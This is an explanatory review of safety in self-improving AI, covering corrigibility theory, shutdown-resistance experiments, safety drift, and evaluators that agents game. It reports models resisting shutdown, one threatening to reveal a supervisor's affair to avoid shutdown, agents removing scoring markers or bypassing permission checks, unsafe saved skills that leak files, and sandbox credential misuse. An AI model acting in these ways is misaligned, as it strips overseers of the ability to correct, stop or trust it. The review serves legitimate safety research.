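In Wang and colleagues' simplest example, an agent classifies numbers with a polynomial and may add a term whenever this increases its utility. Each addition seems justified, but if nothing limits the number of terms, the agent can eventually fit any finite set of examples, however meaningless. The researchers prove that learning remains guaranteed for every possible distribution of data if and only if all the models the agent could reach, taken together, have a finite limit on their capacity, which is a stricter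 condition than limiting each version separately.

One proposed rule has two gates. A new version has to beat the old one on separate test data by more than 2ε + τ, where ε allows for measurement error and τ is the improvement required. It also has to stay within a family of models whose capacity limit, K, was fixed beforehand. With high probability, each accepted change then reduces the true error rate by at least τ. If an agent starts with 30% errors, the best possible rate is 10% and τ is 1%, it can make at most 20 changes.

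The rule requires a lot of data. With *n* test examples, ε is roughly the square root of K/*n*. For a capacity of only 100 and 10,000 test examples, ε is about 0.1, so a new version would have to cut the error rate by more than 20 percentage points. The capacity of a large neural network is in the billions, and no realistic test set would be big enough. But such networks often do well on new cases, so learning can succeed without the guarantee. The theorem is better evidence against relying on rising test scores alone than it is for any particular limit on self-modification.

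*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies this reasoning to safety. People shape a model's behaviour with a limited number of examples and corrections, and rely on the model to generalise from them. If an agent's changes to itself have made it worse at generalising, a correction might alter its behaviour only in the cases people tested. The agent could then pass every safety test despite having become harder to correct.

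The two gates also work only if the agent cannot weaken them, and an agent that gains from having its changes accepted has a reason to loosen the rules. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gates unchangeable, enforcing them from outside, or requiring every change to them to pass a further gate. That further gate would need protection too, and they don't claim to have solved this problem. Amin also uses layered gates, each of which can change only with the approval of the one above. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, warn that when a system changes how it improves itself, earlier safety checks may no longer be valid.

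### Goals that nobody wrote down

A trained neural network has no explicit utility function to protect, because no line of code states what it is trying to achieve. Omohundro anticipated that early systems might have goals buried in an algorithm, but he said a system that foresaw its own later rewrites would have a reason to make its goals explicit so that later versions could serve them.

He also expected such systems to make their preferences consistent. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, wasting time and energy. By removing such inconsistencies, a self-improving system would come to act as if it were maximising a utility function.

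That prediction is weaker than it seems. Everitt and colleagues point out that in an ordinary setting any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that gives the highest score whenever the agent follows its policy. So even if a system acts as if it had a utility function, it may not have a recognisable goal that it would protect.

Inconsistent preferences can also become consistent in more than one way. The traveller could give up any one of its three, and a model trained to be both helpful and cautious might settle conflicts between the two in favour of either. The model's present goals may not determine which, so Omohundro's argument does not show that the result would be what its makers wanted.

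In many current systems, the agent's own goals don't determine which changes are kept. The Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² select new versions by their scores on tasks. A change in goals that didn't lower those scores could go unnoticed, even if the agent would have objected to it. Whether such systems keep their goals therefore depends mainly on what the evaluator measures.

### When the first goal is wrong

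Stable goals are desirable only if the original ones were right. Everitt and colleagues assume that the first utility function captures what people want, and acknowledge that safety against self-modification "is of little consolation" if it does not. When designers try to correct a mistaken goal, a realistic agent compares the same two numbers as before, 10 for keeping the goal and 1 for changing it, and resists. Stable goals therefore don't produce corrigibility, the disposition to accept correction, and designers have to provide it separately.

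A realistic agent may also act to stop its own learning. Suppose its designers have it revise its utility function as it learns more about what people value. Judged by its current utility function, each future revision looks like a change for the worse, so the agent has a reason to freeze its current guess about what people value. It may also switch off exploration, which means trying actions that look worse in order to learn about the world. Either change would leave its early mistakes uncorrected.

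Designers could avoid the problem with values by giving the agent a fixed goal of doing what people value, and having it treat what it learns as information about that goal. Learning would then help the agent pursue the goal without changing it. But someone would still have to specify whose values matter and what counts as evidence of them, and the agent would have the same reason to protect that specification even if it was wrong.

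## Would it accept correction, and build successors that do?

The more firmly an agent protects its goals, the more reason it has to resist people who try to correct it or switch it off. People must also be able to correct any successors it builds. Researchers have proposed several designs that would accept correction, mostly in simple mathematical models, but getting successors to accept it too has been one of the hardest parts of the problem.

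### The conditions for corrigibility

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, set out four conditions that a corrigible agent must meet:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or at least reports the fault.
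4. It preserves people's ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself and creates new systems.

The fourth condition matters most for self-modification, because even an agent that accepted every correction would soon leave people with no control if it built a successor that accepted none.

An agent penalised for deceiving people or blocking the button still gains by misleading its programmers if its goal differs from the intended one, so it has a reason to search for deception that the penalty doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element. They would rather build an agent that has no incentive to deceive or to block the button.

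### Utility indifference

Suppose an agent expects to earn 100 units of value by finishing its task. If shutting down earns it 50, it has a reason to stop people from pressing the shutdown button. If shutting down earns it 150, it has a reason to make them press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. Stuart Armstrong's proposal, utility indifference, adds a correction to the shutdown reward so that the agent always expects the same value whether or not it is shut down. Arbital's *Utility indifference* adds the aim that the agent should want to keep the button working even when it can modify itself.

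The version that Soares and colleagues analysed fails at this. In one of their examples, an agent writes software for heavy construction machines and can choose whether the machines obey a shutdown command. The table adds illustrative numbers to this example, assuming that leaving out the shutdown command makes the work slightly more efficient.

| | With a stop control | Without one |
|---|---|---|
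| Task value if nobody presses the button | 100 | 101 |
| Shutdown value if somebody does | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction | +100 | +1,101 |
| Corrected value if somebody presses it | 100 | 101 |

The agent leaves out the stop control to gain one unit, however much damage the machines would do after a shutdown command, because the correction compensates it for all of that damage. *Human Control* (2023), by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, describes the same weakness in indifferent agents, which do not prepare for a shutdown instruction and so may build subagents that ignore one.

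The agent can also gain by pressing its own button. Suppose it earns 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The correction then makes a press worth 10 too, so the agent expects 10 however the coin lands.

Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might solve the coin problem. They think the successor problem is harder, because compensating the agent for a shutdown is central to the method. Armstrong's own version avoids it, but the agent then acts as if it had false beliefs and takes bad gambles.

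### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that has an incentive to accept shutdown. The robot tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

Suppose a robot is considering an action worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 8 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A perfect judge would allow the action only if it was good, so deferring to one is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. A judge who errs 20% of the time would block some good actions and allow some bad ones, so deferring to that judge is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2. The table also shows what happens when the robot becomes 95% confident that the action is good.

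| Option | 60% confident | 95% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −2 | 8.5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect judge | 6 | 9.5 |
| Defer to a judge who errs 20% of the time | 3.2 | 7.4 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly. With the judge who errs 20% of the time, the robot stops deferring once it is more than about 89% confident. At 95% confidence, it would defer only to someone who erred less than about 9.5% of the time.

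A robot should sometimes not defer to people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. But a system that keeps improving may come to treat all people like the toddler, because it grows more confident while they make errors at the same rate. Designers could keep it artificially uncertain, but this would make it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance between a robot that won't defer and one that defers too much to be useful.

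### Errors in the model of human values

The robot's reason to defer also depends on its programmers having correctly described how human values might vary. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that the robot may not defer if they haven't. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general framework behind the off-switch game, a robot learns what a person values by observing them.

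In Carey's example, there is a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign, so the robot counts a serious harm as a benefit. In half of those cases the harm is real, and the robot ignores the shutdown command and causes a loss of 50. That 5% chance amounts to an average loss of 2.5. The person can gain at most 2, so no strategy makes the robot worth running. Observing the person more doesn't help, because the same error distorts how the robot interprets everything it learns.

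If the programmers instead hard-code the robot to obey the command, the person can expect to gain 0.9. But if the robot can avoid the situations in which the command is available, the faulty robot avoids them, and the person can again expect a loss.

A defender of the off-switch game could reply that the robot should also be uncertain about whether its programmers made mistakes. Carey answers that the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that the necessary calculations are intractable. Carey would prefer a shutdown mechanism that depends on one small, verified piece of code. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) keeps the game but makes the shutdown instruction a separate part of the person's message. It requires preferences about the task and about shutting down to be independent of each other.

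### Thornley's theorems

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems about which kinds of preferences make an agent interfere with its shutdown button.

Under the first theorem, an agent that prefers its button to stay unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it, and an agent that prefers the button pressed will try to get it pressed. The theorem has six conditions. Most are ordinary consistency requirements, such as that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Another is that the agent has no preference about tampering with the button, apart from its effects.

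The second theorem shows that it is hard for a useful agent to be indifferent about the button. For example, suppose an agent that discovers facts can find from zero to five of them in either a short run or a long one. That gives 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent is indifferent between three facts in a short run and three in a long run, it must prefer four in a long run to three in a short one. It can therefore be indifferent about at most six of the pairs, and in the other 30 or more it has a reason to influence when it shuts down.

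The third theorem is that a patient agent, one willing to give up something now for a larger benefit later, will sometimes also make sacrifices now to control the button later. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up. Long research projects need patient agents, so this problem would affect some of the most useful ones.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the first theorem leaves out the information an agent gets from a request to shut down. A dog may want to eat something disgusting it found in the street, but still drop it when its owner tells it to. Similarly, an urgent request suggests that carrying on may be harmful, and an agent that respects people's wishes would care whether it had disobeyed them. Such an agent might not want to shut down until someone asked it to.

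Thornley replies that developers can't yet be confident they have trained such an aversion to disobedience. "Tampering with the button" is a complicated concept, and the aversion would have to be general and strong enough to hold in situations that training never covered. Thorstad is right that the theorems alone don't show that catastrophe is likely. But developers who rely on an agent to shut down need evidence that it violates at least one of Thornley's conditions, and the claim that it probably respects people is weak evidence of this.

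### Incomplete preferences

Thornley proposes breaking the condition called completeness, which requires that, given any two options, an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. People often violate it. Someone who cannot choose between a career in music and one in law may still be unable to choose if the law firm offers another $100 a year. If they had been exactly indifferent, the extra money would have led them to choose law.

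The resulting agent has preferences only between runs of the same length. It prefers finding five facts to finding four if both runs end at the same time, but has no preference between a short run and a long one. It therefore has no reason to use resources to delay or hasten its shutdown.

Thorstad describes a test of this idea by Carissa Cullen and colleagues in 2026. They trained small agents to collect coins on a grid, where stepping on a button made the game last longer. The agents learned to choose between the game lengths almost at random, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whichever length they got.

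Thorstad's main objection is the loss in performance. Suppose the game lasts two steps, and pressing the button adds three more. The agent still chooses at random whether to press it, however many coins it could collect in the longer game. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this loss. A defender can reply that it is deliberate, because an agent that valued extra time for the coins it could collect would also value preventing its own shutdown.

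The grid tests show that training can produce these preferences in very simple agents. Self-modifying systems are harder because someone has to define when a run ends. If the original shuts down while its successor keeps working, an agent that counts only its own running time would have no reason to object.

### Ranking deference first

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes giving the agent five separate objectives, in this order:

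1. Defer to people by waiting for approval.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid irreversible effects.
5. Do the assigned task.

Each objective gets a weight, and the gaps between the weights are large enough that the task can never outweigh safety. For example, suppose the value of the task ranges from −10 to +10, and the agent scores +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without approval. The task can change the total by at most 20, while waiting instead of acting changes it by twice the weight on waiting. If these were the only two objectives, any weight above 10 would make waiting the better choice. Nayebi proves that with suitable weights and a single decision, the agent's best policy is always to wait for approval.

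He extends the result to agents that make many decisions, create other agents and learn their objectives imperfectly. The probability of a violation then has an upper limit that depends on the size of the errors. But the theorem's conditions can hold only if γ, which is how much the agent values each step relative to the one before, is below 1/9. This is because the safety margin for avoiding irreversible effects must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of all the weights, yet it is smaller than the weight of that objective, which is less than a quarter of the sum. An agent with such a low γ is far too short-sighted to run a research project.

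Nayebi handles successors by having every new agent inherit the five objectives word for word. But if an attacker has altered an agent, no general procedure can determine whether it will ever violate the conditions. The altered agent might, for example, do something forbidden only if a certain computer program eventually stops. A procedure that could always predict the behaviour of such agents could also determine whether any program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

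He proposes checking a limited number of steps instead of the agent's whole future, and shows that this can be done efficiently. That is reasonable for a short task, but a self-modifying system may make the change that matters after the check ends. Copying the objectives also doesn't guarantee the same behaviour if a successor interprets the world differently. Waiting for approval could mean something different for an agent that has split its work among thousands of others.

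### Corrigibility as the only goal

In 2024, Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, proposed a more radical approach: making corrigibility an agent's only goal. The agent would aim only to help the people responsible for it understand it and fix its flaws. It would still do useful work, but only because they asked it to.

Harms's proposal is attractive because an agent whose only goal is to be correctable would have no other goal to weigh against correction. Soares and colleagues could not say how much effort an agent should put into staying correctable when it also has a task to finish. They warn against the answer "at all costs", since the agent might then waste valuable resources repeatedly checking that it can shut down. An agent with Harms's single goal would presumably stop checking when people told it to.

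The more serious objection is that such an agent would have no values to stop it from helping its owner do harm. Nayebi proves that an agent can be corrigible without benefiting people, and the reverse. A supporter can reply that people who discover a mistake could still correct an obedient system, whereas one with the wrong fixed values might resist. This reply works for honest mistakes, but not for owners who intend the harm. Nobody has yet shown how to train a powerful system to have this goal and no others.

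### Experiments on shutdown in 2025

Today's language models don't follow any of these designs. Developers train them to follow instructions and finish tasks, and researchers have tested what happens when a shutdown interrupts a task.

Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that requesting the next problem would trigger its shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

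Clearer instructions made the models much less likely to resist shutdown. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown requests, GPT-5 never resisted and o3 resisted 2% of the time, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the prompt added that shutdown came before the current task, and to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

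Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that the models were probably confused by conflicting instructions. When they told three models that the way to comply was to keep requesting problems, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained that the model was being shut down so that a more capable system could replace it. If the models had been trying to preserve themselves, that explanation should have made them resist more.

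Their result is good evidence against a general drive for self-preservation in these models. It is less reassuring about safety, because people may not have time to word a command perfectly in an emergency. The theory also doesn't require a drive for self-preservation, since an agent whose only goal is to finish its task has a reason to avoid interruption.

In another 2025 study, Aengus Lynch and colleagues had Claude 4 read invented company emails implying that a supervisor planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Ambiguity does not easily explain this result. The scenario was artificial, so the result shows that the behaviour is possible, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use.

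### A larger test in 2026

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested shutdown in more ordinary work. They inserted requests to stop into records of AI agents working on software, then observed how seven models responded. The requests took six forms, including a direct order to stop, a cancelled task and a budget warning. Each model could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from its authorised operator.

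Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on SWE-bench, 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers, and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. Biyani and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tests without the signature check. In a third set, they hid a request to stop inside the data the agent was reading, and the agent was supposed to ignore it. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

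| Model | Failed to comply, with signature check | Failed to comply, without it | Wrongly obeyed a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

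Most models almost always complied when they could verify a request, so some of the disobedience without that check was reasonable caution. Fable 5 often ignored unsigned requests, but it also ignored almost all hidden ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually obeyed both kinds, so an outsider could easily stop it.

In the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models wrote that they wanted to finish or submit their work first. Others treated the budget warning as a deadline, and Kimi K3 wrote that it needed to apply its fix quickly "before running out of budget".

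These tests begin when the request arrives, so an agent that had persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score. They also cover only goals the models received in their instructions. A model with a harmful goal from training might behave differently, particularly if it could recognise the test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate how likely each record was to come from an evaluation. The average estimate was 98% for Terminal-Bench 2 and 79% for the developers' sessions.

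### Would corrigibility pass to successors?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2017 that corrigibility could reinforce itself. An agent that wants people to stay in control would try to build a successor they could control. Even if it were only roughly corrigible, it would help people find its flaws, which would make the next version better.

Whether this works depends on why the agent accepts correction. The utility-indifferent agent that Soares and colleagues studied would not give up even a tiny amount of utility to make its successor obey a shutdown command. The robot in the off-switch game defers because people know something that it doesn't, and it may expect its successor to need their guidance less.

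The robot in the earlier example is 60% confident in an action and defers to a person who errs 20% of the time. If it could build a successor that would judge the action correctly 95% of the time, letting that successor decide alone would be worth 0.6 × 0.95 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.05 × 20 = 5.3, compared with 3.2 for deferring to the person. A robot that defers today would therefore prefer a successor that doesn't, even though its goal is still to do what is best for the person.

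Goal preservation can help if obeying shutdown commands is part of the goal. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), by Koen Holtman, describes an agent whose reward function includes its shutdown behaviour. The agent has an incentive to protect that function, and therefore to build successors that also shut down on command. The paper's proof assumes a favourable environment and some physical safeguards. The agent would have the same incentive to protect any mistake in the shutdown rules.

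Even an agent that tries to build corrigible successors may sometimes fail. If each generation has an independent 99% chance of passing on corrigibility, the chance that it survives 100 generations is 37%. If people and the agent together catch and repair nine out of ten failures, the chance rises to 90%. Christiano's argument depends on such repairs, so it works for flaws that leave the agent honest and willing to report them, but not for a flaw that makes the agent hide its flaws.

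Successors can inherit faults that nobody intended. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment with Hyperagents in which contaminated test tasks led the system to add a lasting instruction to skip a security check. Later versions kept the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on uncontaminated tasks.

None of the shutdown experiments asked a model to design its successor. Researchers could test this by asking a model to build an agent for some task, giving the model a slight incentive to leave out a stop control, and seeing whether it includes one without being told to.

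## Does safety survive repeated updates in practice?

When agents update themselves to get better at a task, they often become less safe, even if nobody is trying to corrupt them. Safety drift, the gradual loss of a safety property over successive updates, has appeared in experiments on every part of an agent that can change. But most of these experiments are short, and updates that developers select for safety can reverse the loss.

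### Misevolution

Shao, Ren and colleagues ran the first broad set of tests in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025). They use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways. They studied changes to four parts of an agent: the model's weights, its memory, its tools and its workflow (the steps it follows to produce an answer).

Absolute Zero is a method that updates a model's weights by having it invent coding problems and learn from solving them. Every model tested gave safe answers less often after this training, although the training data contained nothing openly harmful. In a run of 200 training steps, with a safety test every 10 steps, the safety score declined gradually. An agent that operates a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing sites after it had trained itself.

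The memory test used SE-Agent, a coding agent that writes down strategies from past tasks. After it spent three rounds fixing ordinary bugs, the researchers asked it for malicious code. The workflow test used AFlow, which searches for a better series of steps. The table shows how both agents responded to harmful coding requests and how much of the lost safety a simple warning in the prompt restored.

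| | Before updates | After updates | With a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: carried out the request | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: carried out the request | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

AFlow's best workflow wrote three answers to each problem and then chose one, favouring detailed answers. The most detailed answer to a harmful request is often the most dangerous, so this last step could make the system less safe even though the workflow looked harmless.

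The memory result might have a simpler explanation than misevolution. The agent's saved strategies were part of its prompt, and any long block of coding advice might make a model less likely to refuse. A comparison with neutral text of the same length would show how much of the drop in refusals came from the agent's experience.

In another memory test, seven models played sales, service, medical and financial agents. Each had a record of past cases and their ratings. In more than 60% of cases, leading models copied highly rated actions that went against the interests of the user or the business. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, offered a user who had been shot only reassurance and a suggestion to breathe deeply. The researchers found no such behaviour when the models had no record. Because they wrote the records by hand, the 60% figure is not an estimate of how often real experience would mislead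 an agent.

In the tool tests, each agent did two similar tasks, the second of which involved a security risk. For example, an agent might write a program to unpack compressed files, save it as a tool, then use it on a file designed to overwrite parts of the system. Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely on 65.5% of the second tasks. This is better evidence of poor security than of drift, because a model that had never saved a tool might have made the same mistakes.

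### Harm carried by saved skills

In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) traced how harm passes from one task to another. Between tasks, they erased everything except the agent's library of skills, which are saved instructions for doing a job. In one example, a user asks a coding agent for a script that sends private configuration files to a team's server, and tells it to save the script as the standard setup. Many tasks later, someone asks only for the standard setup, and the agent installs a script that leaks the files.

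Each test had 18 learning tasks, half of them malicious, followed by three harmless tasks in a new session. The researchers tried 21 combinations of agents and learning methods. All 21 saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the new session. Learning also made the agents better at harmless work in 15 combinations, so a company that measured only usefulness would often have kept the changes.

All the agents ran on the same language model, so the 21 results are not independent. Few ordinary users would supply so many malicious tasks. Pu and colleagues describe a study by Weixiang Zhao and colleagues that found a similar effect without an attacker. A web agent became more likely to take unsafe actions after storing records of harmless tasks it had completed. Storing records of refusals made it safer, but it also refused more legitimate requests.

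### SAHOO

In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tried to detect drift while a model was improving its work. Their Goal Drift Index compares each new answer with the model's first one. Differences in meaning make up 38% of the index, shifts in the overall distribution of answers 29%, changes in length and format 21%, and changes in vocabulary 12%. The researchers fitted these weights, and a limit of 0.44, to examples people had labelled as drifting or not.

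The system also checks each answer against explicit constraints, such as writing valid Python or not inventing facts. If an answer breaks one, the system points this out in the next prompt and asks the model to fix it. The process stops if the index passes its limit, an answer meets none of the constraints, or the model seems likely to lose its earlier gains. It also stops when answers no longer improve, or after about 20 cycles.

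Sahoo and colleagues tested the system on 63 tasks of each of three kinds, using Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model.

| Task | Quality before | Quality after | Average drift | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

The method worked best where the rules were precise. On the truthfulness tasks, quality barely improved, and more than half of the violations were invented facts.

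These results are weak evidence about self-modification. In each cycle the model revised its answer in response to a prompt, which is closer to Self-Refine than to a system that changes its own weights. The researchers did not run the same cycles without the safeguards, so the results don't show how much drift the safeguards prevented. The paper also gives two different figures, 27.5% and 91.5%, for the share of tasks on which the model's answers stabilized.

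More seriously, the index measures change rather than harm. An answer unrelated in meaning to the original scores 0.5 on the scale for meaning, which adds only 0.19 to the index. Deleting "not" from a safety instruction might barely change the index. If the first answer was already harmful, staying close to it would count as success, a limitation Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge.

### Small losses that add up

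Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, use "evolutionary safety" to mean the study of how safety properties weaken, persist or recover as a system builds on its own improvements. They compare two coding agents that start with the same failure, getting past a permission check. The first agent does not keep the trick after the task ends, but the second saves it as a skill, earns a high score and uses it again. A later model may then learn the trick by training on the second agent's work.

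A failure that is rare in any single update becomes likely over enough updates, as in the earlier example of corrigibility passing through 100 generations. The table extends that calculation to other failure rates and numbers of updates, showing the chance that a safety property survives if each update is independent of the others.

| Chance that each update keeps the property | After 10 updates | After 100 | After 1,000 |
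|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Real updates are not independent. If a training method does no harm the first time, it may be harmless every time, and then the table overstates the risk. But if one bad update makes the next more likely, as when an agent saves a faulty skill and builds others on it, the table understates the risk.

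Shao and colleagues observed both gradual and sudden losses of safety. Safety declined slowly when models trained their own weights. A customer service agent with a growing memory stayed stable for more than 50 rounds, then granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned to associate refunds with good ratings. Its safety had collapsed by round 60.

### Gamed and stale evaluators

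An update usually survives because an evaluator approves it, so a faulty evaluator can spoil every later version. In *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), AI agents practised robot tasks and saved useful code for later ones. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes one simulated run in which the agent saved a program for recognising success. Of the 699 later attempts the program passed, about 636 (91%) were failures. The run finished with a success rate of 4.6%, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two similar runs without the program. Those two runs also differed substantially from each other, so the faulty program may not explain the whole gap.

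That agent made a mistake, but some others score well without doing the job. When Zhang and colleagues had the Darwin Gödel Machine try to stop its agents from making up tool results, one agent earned a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect made-up results.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model learned mathematics from a judge that marked each answer right or wrong. Training collapsed in five of ten runs after the model found answers that the judge wrongly accepted, 88% of which were empty.

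Successors can also inherit cheating. In another experiment in the same review, researchers trained six models on examples of earlier work, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of further training, and their real performance collapsed. Two of eight models that had not seen the examples also learned to cheat, but their performance only levelled off.

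An evaluator that starts out accurate can also become less accurate as the system changes. Early in training, a robot arm mostly misses an object, so a sensor that detects whether the object has left the table is a good test. Later the arm may lift the object every time but crush it, and the sensor will still report success. Luo and colleagues describe a similar problem in PlayWorld, where a robot practises inside a learned simulation of the world. As training continued, the robot's simulated scores kept rising while its success on real hardware fell, because it had learned to exploit small errors in the simulation.

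To prevent this, Luo and colleagues suggest keeping the evaluator fixed during each update. They would then test it against new real outcomes, revise it if necessary and rescore the old data. This requires a measure of success that the system cannot influence, such as physical measurements or human checks.

Fixed evaluators do not always fail. In *CriticHack* (2026), robots trained against a frozen success checker improved their true success rate by 15.8 percentage points without picking the wrong object more often. The researchers had built this checker partly from the behaviour of robots trained against other learned evaluators, which probably included some of the ways robots exploit a checker. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of such checkers, finds that researchers have hardly studied how long a robot can train against one before the checker's scores become unreliable.

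### Changes to the selection rule

Even a fixed rule for choosing updates can favour harmful ones. Gong and colleagues give an example with two candidates, one that acts harmfully 10% of the time and another 30%. Choosing between them at random gives an average rate of 20%. A rule that always picks the second, perhaps because it finishes more tasks, gives a rate of 30%, which is 10 percentage points higher than random choice.

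If a system can edit the rule that governs its choices, a single bad edit affects every later choice. An unsafe skill harms only the tasks that use it, but removing the security check on new skills could let in hundreds of unsafe ones.

There is little direct evidence for this mechanism. Some comes from the contaminated Hyperagents run, and some from an experiment by Pu and colleagues in which an agent's skills and its evaluator changed together. After the researchers removed the evaluator's fixed reference points, one of its measures of report quality passed almost every report, while a separate score for the agent's skills improved.

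Developers can detect when an evaluator has become more lenient by keeping old versions of both the system and the evaluator. Suppose the first version of a system scored 60 under the first evaluator, and the tenth version scores 80 under the tenth evaluator. If the first version scores 75 under the tenth evaluator, then 15 of the 20 points of apparent progress came from easier marking. This comparison doesn't determine who should approve changes to the evaluator.

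### Reward-seeking in ordinary training

The same pressures exist when people run the training. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers through a long series of small updates that an evaluator chooses. The model may learn to do the task well or to work out what the evaluator rewards and provide that.

Højmark and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for the second kind of learning in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from several points in one training run and taught each version that its grader would reward one behavior while its users or developers wanted another. The later versions more often chose the behavior the grader would reward. The run included no safety training, so the result shows what reinforcement learning can do by itself but doesn't show how released models behave.

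*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of why such traits spread. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. A trick specific to one coding exercise earns a reward only there, while working out what the grader rewards helps in almost every environment. Developers vary the training partly to stop models from learning narrow tricks, but if the prediction is right, doing so could encourage a more general kind of gaming.

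### Updates that restore safety

Updates can make a system safer if the rule for choosing them takes safety into account. Pu and colleagues describe ReSI, which picks the candidate with the largest safety gain among those that still follow instructions and help with harmless requests. Four models each went through one to three accepted rounds, and the final tests included attack methods the models had not seen. SIGMA, another system in the survey, has a model write and grade its own safety exercises. One round improved the model's safety without reducing its general ability.

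Mao and colleagues also built a safeguard called SafeEvolve, which checks a skill when the agent saves it and again when a later task retrieves it. One model identifies unsafe steps, and another can delete or narrow them but cannot add anything. SafeEvolve cut the rate of harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%. It also made the agent less useful there, because some of the deleted steps were needed for legitimate work. A gentler version kept nearly all the usefulness and still cut harm by 16 percentage points.

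Repairs like these can limit how much the risk builds up over many updates. Suppose each update has a 1% chance of breaking a safety property, and each later update has a 20% chance of repairing it. In the long run, the property holds about 95% of the time. Each lapse still lasts five updates on average, which is tolerable for a fault such as excessive refunds but could be disastrous in a system with access to weapons or power grids.

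Some newer models also behave better than the ones they replaced. In a test reported in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running code. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than other recent Claude models to express suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

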